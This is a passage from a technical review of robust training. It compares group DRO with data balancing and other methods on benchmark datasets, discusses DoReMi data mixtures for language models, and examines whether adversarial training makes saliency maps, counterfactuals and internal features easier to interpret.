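| Model A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% |
| Model B | 6% | 12% | 6.3% |

Standard training favours A, and group DRO favours B. Among 10,000 users, B makes 380 more errors than A in the large group and 140 fewer in the small one. If all errors are equally harmful, A is the better choice. B is better if an error in the small group does more than 2.7 times as much harm as one in the large group, or if the developer has promised a minimum standard for everyone.

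The choice also depends on who the future users are. B has the lower average error when the small group makes up more than 12.5% of users. If that group's share grows from 5% to 15%, B's average error will be 6.9% and A's 7.7%, so a developer who expects this growth has reason to prefer B even if they care only about the average.

### The group DRO update

Sagawa and colleagues train the model and adjust the group weights at the same time. One step runs like this:

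1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for each, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the parameters with the gradient of the loss, multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose the two groups in the example start with equal weights, and the small group has an average loss of 0.40 and the other group 0.02. If these losses stayed fixed, a step size of 0.1 would raise the small group's weight to 59% after ten draws from each group and to 98% after a hundred. In practice the small group's loss falls as its weight rises, and once it drops below the other group's loss, the small group's weight starts to fall again. An earlier algorithm instead picked the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable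 in some settings.

Without a search for damaging inputs, group DRO takes less than 5% more time than standard training for the same number of epochs.

### Why it needs strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets with misleading cues. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a model can learn to rely on those words.

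| Test accuracy in the worst group | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, trained to the end | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, trained to the end | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Standard, strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Standard, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

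When networks were trained to convergence, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. A large network can memorise every training example, including all 1,387 blond men. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the worst-group and average losses are both already near their minimum. But memorising those examples doesn't teach the network to recognise other blond men.

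Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data, so some errors remain, and the training method affects which groups they fall in. Under a strong regularisation penalty on Waterbirds, the standard model got 97.6% of all training images right but only 35.7% in its worst group, while the group DRO model got 97.5% right in its worst group. The penalty that worked was 10,000 times the usual setting on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, so a developer who keeps the default settings may see no benefit from group DRO. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties didn't help, but early stopping did.

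Small groups also lose more accuracy on new data. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. Their best value on Waterbirds was $C$ = 2, which adds 0.27 for the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498 images). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

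### Simple balancing often does as well

A developer can also balance the groups before training, either by drawing examples from each group equally often, which repeats the rare ones, or by discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods with group DRO, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and running every combination five times. The table shows their results alongside the best results from Sagawa and colleagues. The fourth dataset, CivilComments, consists of online comments to be classified as toxic or not.

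| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Sagawa and colleagues* | | | | |
| Standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% | – |
| Equal sampling | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | – |
| *Idrissi and colleagues* | | | | |
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
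| Discarding examples | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The two studies differ most in their results for standard training. On Waterbirds, group DRO beat standard training by 28 points in the earlier study and by less than two in the later one. On CelebA, the gain shrank from 41 points to seven. Better tuning of the standard models probably explains most of this, so the original figures overstate what group DRO adds for a developer who tunes carefully.

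Discarding examples works surprisingly well. On Waterbirds it leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the data, yet it gave the best result in the later study. Averaged over the datasets, an epoch took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Discarding examples was also much less sensitive to regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, it lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy, while group DRO lost 10.3. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can help a linear classifier when the data contain many extreme values. But the networks in these experiments had already learned general features from large collections of images or text, and a model trained from scratch on 224 photographs would do far worse.

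The main evidence for group DRO comes from MultiNLI, where it beat equal sampling by 13 points in one study and by eight in the other. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the negation words mislead the model in only a small share of cases, so balancing discards useful data to fix a minor problem. Group DRO can instead give the rare groups only as much weight as they need. Sagawa and colleagues also defend group DRO on theoretical grounds. For simple models whose loss has a single valley, some fixed set of weights always gives the same result as group DRO. For neural networks there may be no such weights, and even where they exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

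Equal sampling is therefore the sensible first attempt for most developers. Group DRO is worth trying if equal sampling leaves a large gap between groups or would discard most of a dataset that the model needs.

### Populations missing from the training data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained models on several kinds of data and tested them on a kind the models had never seen. For example, they trained models on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested them on sketches. The study covered seven datasets, nine training methods and 45,900 networks. Standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy and group DRO averaged 65.5%. No method beat standard training by more than one percentage point on average.

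Most of group DRO's deficit came from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and standard training scored 41.2%. Without DomainNet, group DRO scored 70.1% and standard training 70.9%, according to later results quoted in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022). *ERM++* (2023) reports that a better-tuned version of standard training beat all the recent methods on the same benchmark.

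These results are consistent with the gains on CelebA and MultiNLI. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training groups, and a set of sketches is not a mixture of photographs and cartoons. But the results are evidence against the idea that training for the worst known group also prepares a model for unknown groups. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who needs to classify cartoons can usually collect and label a few.

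In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and sorted the results by type of shift. The methods consistently improved results where the main problem was a misleading cue or a rare class. They helped little or not at all where an attribute, such as a demographic trait, was rare, and did worse than standard training where the attribute was missing from the training data.

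In their main comparison, nobody had group labels, so group DRO had to treat each class as a group. It averaged 64.5% worst-group accuracy, against 64.3% for sampling the classes equally and 59.9% for standard training. CVaR training, which focuses on the examples with the highest loss, reached only 57.8%. Deep feature reweighting, which trains a network normally and then retrains only its last layer on balanced data, did best at 66.2%. The retraining takes very little extra computing, so it's a good option for a developer who already has a trained model.

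Yang, Zhang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower precision in their worst class. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. A model may find more of the sick patients in a neglected group by raising more false alarms, so a developer should check both measures.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often report methods that beat group DRO, but the conditions differ from paper to paper. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* proposes a method that allows for uncertainty about each group's own distribution, which plain group DRO takes as given. On the shifted census data, the method reached 61% worst-group accuracy, five points above group DRO. The standard deviations were four to six points, so the difference may be due to chance.

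A good score on fixed groups is weak evidence that a method will do well when the make-up of a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the make-up of the minority group in the test data, for instance by changing which species of bird it contained. Most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, one method had been slightly ahead of the paper's own on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change.

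Delzer and Bender (2026) ran a more independent test in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They deliberately used little data and very strong misleading cues, and left the same cues in the validation data, which developers use to choose settings. Methods that first analyse which features a model relies on generally did better than group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The most consistent one adds edited copies of training images to break the link between the cue and the label. However, they applied group DRO to models that had already learned the cue, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training, so the test may understate group DRO's value.

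### The cost of group labels

Most of the expense of group DRO comes from finding out which group each example belongs to, rather than from computing. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by the group labels they need. Group DRO needs them for the whole training set, while deep feature reweighting and Just Train Twice need them only for validation data. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first one got wrong. Some methods look for the groups on their own and need no group labels.

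Methods that seem to do without group labels often still use them for tuning. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method used group labels to select the final model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points, more than its advantage over standard training tuned with group labels.

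Choosing models by their accuracy in the worst class can partly substitute for choosing them by worst-group accuracy, and it requires only the ordinary class labels. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this on six datasets, the chosen models' worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below the best available, compared with 15.0 points below when they chose by overall accuracy. The method works less well if the neglected group is spread evenly across the classes.

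Suppose a company has 100,000 records and a person needs ten seconds to assign one to a group. Labelling them all takes about 278 hours, while labelling 5,000 for validation takes about 14. But if the smallest group makes up 1% of the records, those 5,000 contain only about 50 of its members. An accuracy of 80% measured on 50 examples has a standard error of nearly six points, so the company can't reliably tell a good setting from a slightly better one. Delzer and Bender encountered this problem in their experiments and consider it a serious obstacle in safety-critical work. Looking for additional members of the small group, instead of labelling records at random, would help.

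### When one group can't improve

Group DRO can also be too conservative. Suppose one group consists of blurred photographs, on which no model can get below 30% error. The worst-group error is then at least 30%, so a model that reaches 30% on the blurred photographs gets the same score whether its error in every other group is 29% or 5%. Training shifts weight to the blurred photographs and leaves little for the other groups, even though they could still improve. Wrong labels in a small group have the same effect.

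A developer can reduce the problem by measuring each group's loss against the loss achievable for that group. To do this, the developer trains a reference model, then minimises the largest gap across groups between the new model's loss and the reference model's. If a group's loss stays high, its data is worth checking for faults before training on it more heavily.

### Language models

*DoReMi* (2023) uses this correction to choose the training data for language models. Its groups are sources of text, such as web pages, books and computer code, and some are much harder to predict than others. The method first trains a small reference model, then uses group DRO to train a second small model on its excess loss over the reference. The group weights, averaged over that second run, set the proportion of each source in a large model's training data. Worst-group training serves only to find a mixture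 that improves overall performance. On the Pile, a public collection of text, the paper reports that the weights worked for models 30 times larger than the small ones and made training 2.6 times faster.

*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) later tested *DoReMi* against the sampling proportions of OLMo, an open language model, and did not find this advantage. The table gives the loss on five sets of test questions, where lower is better.

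| Mixture and training operations | Science | Translation | Mathematics | Programming | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DoReMi* (proportional), $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.48 | 2.54 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| *DoReMi* (uniform), $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.96 | 6.02 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 1.77 |
| OLMo proportions, $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.40 | 2.55 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| OLMo proportions, $1 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.46 | 2.98 | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.50 |

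With equal computing, the OLMo proportions did better than *DoReMi* on everything except translation, where the two were practically level. With a third of the computing, they still beat the better version of *DoReMi* on the same four tests. The gap between the two *DoReMi* versions also shows how much the result depends on how the developer sets up the method. The original experiment used a different baseline, so its 2.6-fold speed-up over the Pile's own proportions may be real. But the speed-up doesn't carry over to a comparison with a well-chosen mixture, which is the comparison that matters to a developer.

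Researchers have also used group DRO in later stages of training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts problems by difficulty and treats each level as a group, so that easy problems don't dominate training. The hardest level needs monitoring because, like the blurred photographs, it can absorb the weight if it contains problems that the model can't yet solve at all.

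In preference training, a language model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the groups could be communities of raters. Standard training mostly follows the largest community, and group DRO would give a dissatisfied minority more influence. But if any two raters in one community disagree 40% of the time, no model can predict more than about 72% of their choices, so the loss for that community stays high. Group DRO would then give the most weight to the least consistent ratings. Results from image and text classifiers are weak evidence here, because those tasks have agreed correct answers. A fair test would compare group DRO with sampling equally from each community, with both methods tuned equally well.

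## Are robustly trained models easier to explain?

Adversarial training makes explanations of image classifiers look more sensible to people, and in several tests it also makes the explanations describe the classifier more accurately. There is little evidence that these improved explanations help people do any task better. The case that adversarial training improves explanations is weaker for tabular data and language models.

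An explanation can seem sensible to people, describe the network accurately, or help people predict what the network will do, and it can do one of these without the others. Suppose a program explains a network's decisions by outlining the main object in every photograph. People would find the outlines sensible, but the program would draw the same ones for a network that relied entirely on the background. A printout of all the parameters describes a network exactly but helps nobody predict what it will do.

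### Clearer gradients

Most of the research concerns the input gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each pixel. Developers often draw it as a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels with the largest gradients. For a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the gradient equals those weights for every input. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image, so people use it to explain individual decisions.

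Tsipras and colleagues drew these maps for networks trained on digits and photographs. The maps looked like noise for networks with standard training, but followed edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained networks, even though the values had only been rescaled and clipped. They also used PGD to alter images, allowing far larger changes than in training. The altered images looked like noisy versions of the originals for standard networks, but for robust networks they took on features of another class and could often pass for members of it. Tsipras and colleagues call the gradient experiments "only exploratory", and readers have to judge the pictures by eye.

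### Recovering an image from its representation

The last layer before the output holds a list of numbers, the network's representation of the image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested whether images with similar representations also look similar. They took a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$, and used gradient descent to find the change to the source that minimises

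$$\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|,$$

where $R$ is the representation. With a standard ResNet-50, the altered image often still looked like the source, although its representation nearly matched the target's. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it came to resemble the target. This also worked when the search started from random noise and when the target belonged to a class that was missing from the training data.

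Robustness to small changes doesn't by itself imply this result. In the robust networks, the search had to change the source by much more than the training limit before its representation came close to the target's. Training on small changes therefore also affected how the networks represent images that are far apart.

Engstrom and colleagues chose a single number in a network's representation and altered an image to make that number as large as possible. This mostly produced meaningless patterns with standard networks, but recognisable features with robust ones. In robust networks, the same feature appeared whatever the starting image. It also appeared in the unaltered test images for which the number was highest, which suggests that the alteration process hadn't invented it. A developer can therefore learn more about what a given part of a network responds to when the network is robust.

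### Fragile features

One explanation for the clearer pictures is that robust networks have stopped using patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0,$$

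and robustly useful if it stays useful under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

In the artificial task with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, an attack of 0.06 lowers the strong feature's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.84 and each weak feature's from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features are therefore useful but fragile, and adversarial training drops them.

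Two experiments suggest that real photographs contain such features. In one, Ilyas and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training image with a new one. To make each new image, they altered another randomly chosen image until a robust network gave it nearly the same representation as the original. They gave the new image the original's label, and it contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A network trained on these images with standard methods had good clean accuracy and some robust accuracy on the ordinary test set. When they used a standard network's representations to make the images instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

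In the other experiment, they altered each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. Yet a network trained on it classified unaltered, correctly labelled test images well. Only the small alterations linked the training images to their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also predict the class in real photographs.

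If a standard network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, its noisy saliency map may accurately show what it uses, and a method that tidies up the map may hide this. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model unless the model is trained differently. Adversarial training changes the model, and some of the clean accuracy lost may be due to the same change that makes the explanations clearer.

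Fragile features account for only some adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit these features from "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in a particular network's parameters. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that both kinds can exist.

### Changes that leave the natural data

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a geometric explanation. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, and they lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Some changes to an image, such as turning a dog's head slightly, move it along this surface, while others, such as adding static, move it off.

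Suppose an input has two features that are always equal in real data. A classifier with weights (3, −1) and one with weights (1, 1) give every real input the same score, such as 4 for the input (2, 2). But if an attacker raises the first feature by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, the first classifier's score rises by 0.4 and the second's stays the same. The first classifier's gradient, (3, −1), suggests that one feature counts strongly in favour and the other against, although nothing in the data supports this. An attacker who can move each feature by at most $e$ can lower the first classifier's score by 4$e$ but the second's by only 2$e$. Robust training therefore favours the weights (1, 1), with no loss of clean accuracy.

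In a deep network, the ordinary loss keeps the output sensitive to changes along the surface, because the network uses them to tell the classes apart. It doesn't preserve sensitivity to changes that leave the surface, so robust training can remove that sensitivity without raising the ordinary loss much. Srinivas and colleagues prove that for very small random changes, a network is insensitive to off-surface changes exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the surface. Their evidence that robust training makes a network insensitive in this way comes from experiments, not a proof.

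They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust methods at increasing strengths. At first, sensitivity to off-surface changes fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. With stronger robust training, sensitivity along the surface also fell, as did accuracy. They measured how natural the networks' gradients looked by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to change an image to make it more likely. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. A developer who keeps raising the perturbation limit to get clearer maps may therefore end up with worse maps and a less accurate model.

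The explanation also implies a limit on what gradients can explain. In a photograph of a cat, the ideal classifier's gradient is zero on the background only if the background carries no information about the class. If every part of the image helps to predict the label, even the ideal classifier's gradient highlights the whole image and explains very little.

### Removing the pixels that an explanation ranks highest

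A common test of faithfulness removes pixels in the order the explanation ranks them. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall quickly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, ran such a test on 1,000 images per dataset, using both plain gradients and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Higher scores in the table mean more faithful rankings. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and ImageNette contains ten easy ImageNet classes.

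| Explanation and training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient, standard | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Plain gradient, adversarial | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients, standard | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients, adversarial | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training improved three of the six scores, left one unchanged and slightly lowered two. The explanation method mattered more, since integrated gradients on a standard network beat plain gradients on a robust one in every column. A developer who wants more faithful maps should try a better explanation method first, because that requires no retraining.

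Removal tests have a weakness. An image with missing pixels looks like nothing in the training data, so accuracy may fall because the image is strange, and two networks may differ in how well they cope with this. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, avoid the problem by training new networks. One learns from images that keep only the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients, and another from images that keep only the $k$% with the smallest. The score is

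$$\text{accuracy with the top } k\% \;-\; \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\%.$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40, meaning that the pixels the gradient ranked lowest were more useful for recognising the object than those it ranked highest. Simpler standard networks did no better than random on Fashion-MNIST, but their gradients were informative on the house numbers of SVHN. Robust networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and on SVHN with $k$ at 10 they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than standard ones.

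Shah and colleagues found that larger perturbation limits raised the scores on every dataset, whereas Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients eventually looked less natural as robustness grew. Shah and colleagues may not have used limits large enough to produce such a decline. The two studies also measured different things, so the maps that look most natural may not rank the pixels best.

The retraining test is also limited because it measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which isn't necessarily what the original network used. If a robust network's gradient traces the outline of a shoe, the positions of the kept pixels may reveal the class regardless of their values, which could inflate the scores of robust networks.

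### Gradients that highlight an empty part of the image

Shah and colleagues closed part of this gap with BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the relevant pixels were. Each image has a top half and a bottom half. One half, chosen at random, contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed square pattern that carries no information.

Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and erasing the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they based their decisions on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both halves of the image, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. The researchers call the problem feature leakage, because the gradient for one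 image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images.

A smaller version of the task shows how this can happen. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers is always right, and its gradient is the same for all five because each affects the total equally. The gradient correctly describes how the total would change if a number changed, but it doesn't identify which number gave the class in a particular input. Shah and colleagues prove that standard training of a simple, very wide network can lead to a solution with this kind of gradient.

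Now suppose an attacker can move each number by 0.35. For an input of class +1, the attacker can lower the total from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and flip the answer. A classifier can withstand this by ignoring any number between −0.35 and 0.35 and counting only the part beyond that range. The attacker can then lower the deciding number to 0.65, which still contributes 0.30, and the other four contribute nothing. The gradient of this classifier is zero everywhere except at the deciding number. In the experiment, the adversarially trained network had gradients of this kind.

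This is the best evidence that adversarial training can make explanations more faithful, because the right answer was known in advance. But it comes from very simple images and concerns only plain gradients.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives an altered input that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been €4,000 higher. The explanation is plausible if the altered input resembles real cases with the other outcome.

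Senthilkumar's (2024) bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, compared counterfactuals for standard and robust networks, using small networks trained on MNIST digits and on California Housing, a table with eight features. The search for each counterfactual included a term that kept it consistent with what the network had learned. One version of the search stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, while the other continued to a point that was typical of the new class according to the network. Senthilkumar measured each counterfactual's average distance from the 100 nearest real examples of the target class, so lower values mean more plausible counterfactuals.

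| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Distance when the answer changes | Distance at a typical point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, standard | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Digits, weak attack | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| Digits, strong attack | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, standard | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Housing, weak attack | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
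| Housing, strong attack | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.20 | 2.76 |

For digits, robust training made both kinds of counterfactual more plausible, and the distance at a typical point fell by up to 43%. For housing, it helped only close to the decision boundary, where the distance fell by up to 29%. Further away, the standard network gave more plausible results. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the network's representation of a typical case away from the real data. Small changes rarely alter what a photograph depicts, but they can turn a table row into a different kind of case.

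The result near the boundary matters most to an applicant, who wants the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Training against the weak attack gave almost 60% of the improvement there and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 8.6 points for the strong attack. The weak attack is therefore the better choice if explanation is the goal. But the study covers only one tiny network design per dataset, and a single distance is a crude measure for a table whose columns have different meanings. The results also don't apply to decision trees, which many companies use for such data.

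### Steady explanations and manipulated ones

Making a model easier to explain is different from making its explanations harder to manipulate. A saliency map that always highlights the centre of the picture can't be manipulated by altering the picture, but it explains nothing. A map can also describe a model well on ordinary images and still change completely when somebody alters a few pixels.

Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to images without changing the network's predictions and measured how much the explanation maps changed. The maps of adversarially trained networks stayed more similar. But a measure that relates changes in the map to changes in the network's output got worse on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. This may be partly because adversarial training also makes the output steadier. Slightly blurring the signals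 inside the network during adversarial training reduced the problem. For plain gradients, this hardly changed the measure on CIFAR-10 but helped more on Fashion-MNIST.

Random noise is much weaker than a deliberate attempt to change the map. Bhusal and colleagues cite earlier work that manipulated explanations without changing the predicted label. Adversarial training doesn't directly prevent this, because it searches for changes that raise the loss, and a change that alters only the map and leaves the prediction correct may raise the loss very little.

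Sometimes the attacker is the model's owner. For example, a company can hide its model's use of postcodes from an auditor by training the model to produce harmless-looking explanation maps. Robustness to altered inputs doesn't prevent this, because the company controls the training. An auditor would do better to change the postcodes and check whether the decisions change.

### What people do with the explanations

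There are few controlled studies with people. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) notes that researchers have mostly evaluated saliency maps with computed measures and rarely with human subjects.

Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision gradient maps from standard and robust networks for 20 images. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 without knowing which network had produced it.

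| Training | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | "Sufficient information" | "I trust the classification" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about a point, from "disagree" to roughly neutral. Some students described its maps as sharper but incomplete. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the version with blurring easiest to understand, 27% chose plain adversarial training and 15% chose standard training.

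Trust ratings rose by half, although the robust network made about twice as many errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. If no attacker is present, the clearer maps would lead people to trust the less accurate model more. The study didn't test whether the students could use the maps to do anything, such as spot the network's mistakes.

Studies that did set a task give mixed results for saliency maps in general. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler et al., 2020) found that maps helped people notice some of the image features a network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) found that maps made people better at predicting an AI system's answers on images that fooled it and on its other errors, but worse at predicting its answers on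 images it got right. Neither result shows whether adversarial training would make the maps more useful.

A developer who plans to justify adversarial training on the grounds that it makes models easier to explain can run the missing test. One group sees maps from the standard model, another sees maps from the robust one, and both predict their model's answers on new images. If the true success rates were 60% and 70%, the developer would need about 350 independent answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Most companies could afford to collect that many. The test images should include some that the models get wrong, because people can predict a correct answer just by naming the object in the picture.

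### Likeness to human perception

Some researchers claim more broadly that robust networks see more like people do. They argue that people don't notice small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them has to use features more like the ones people use. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) finds the idea reasonable but points out that the claims rest mostly on pictures of what networks have learned. It calls for a rigorous definition of similarity to human vision and for formal tests.

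Tests on image classifiers give mixed evidence that adversarially trained networks classify images as people do. People sometimes made the same mistakes on altered images as Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting network, but adversarially trained networks misclassified images with heavy fog far more often than a standard network did. People ignore many kinds of change, including shifts in lighting and viewing angle, while adversarial training covers only the changes in the perturbation set. Any likeness to human vision may therefore be limited to small pixel changes.

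### Superposition and language models

For language models, the question is mostly about internal features, because a map of important words explains little about how a model reached its answer. Researchers want to find one unit or direction in the model's activations for each concept, but a model often has more features than neurons and stores several features in shared directions. This is called superposition.

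Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features as arrows spaced 120 degrees apart. Each pair of arrows has an overlap of −0.5, so raising one feature by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. If an attacker raises the second and third features by 0.2 each, the reading of the first falls by 0.2, even though the first feature itself hasn't changed. With thousands of overlapping features, many tiny changes could add up to a large error. The same overlap makes the neurons hard to interpret, since each responds to several unrelated features.

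*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that superposition may be a main cause of adversarial examples. If so, reducing it would make a model both more robust and easier to explain. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between superposition and vulnerability in these toy models.

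The evidence from a real network is less direct. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that try to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time. They reconstructed the activations of ResNet-18 image classifiers more accurately when the classifier was more robust. This is consistent with less superposition, but the measure differs from the one used in the toy models. There was no way to change the amount of superposition in a real model and observe the effect on robustness, so the link could run in one direction only or have a common cause.

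*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarial training reduced superposition in toy models by making them drop features, specifically the fragile ones described by Ilyas and colleagues. With fewer features to store in the same space, there was less overlap, but the remaining features still interfered with each other about as much as before. A robust model may therefore be easier to interpret because it contains fewer features, rather than because training has separated them more cleanly. The paper leaves open whether real models become meaningfully easier to interpret.

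*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many neurons a network would need to store its features without interference. It reports that adversarial training doesn't always lower this number, and that the result depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, which predicts a reduction every time.

Results from toy models and image classifiers are weak evidence that adversarial training makes a language model's features clearer. The training methods also differ, since developers often alter a language model's activations directly instead of its input. A developer could fit sparse autoencoders to the same language model before and after adversarial training and compare the results. A lower reconstruction error wouldn't show that the features had become clearer, because a model's activations are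 easier to reconstruct when it has dropped some of its features, even if the rest are no clearer. Testing whether people who see the features can predict what the model does next would be more informative.

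## How can the costs and benefits be weighed for one system?

Adversarial training is worthwhile when the attacks it stops would have done more harm than the extra mistakes it causes on ordinary inputs. Suppose it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by six percentage points and raises accuracy on attacked inputs from zero to 60%. If every error does the same harm, the benefit equals the harm when attacks make up about 9% of all inputs. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, that threshold falls to about 0.1%.

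### A break-even between two models

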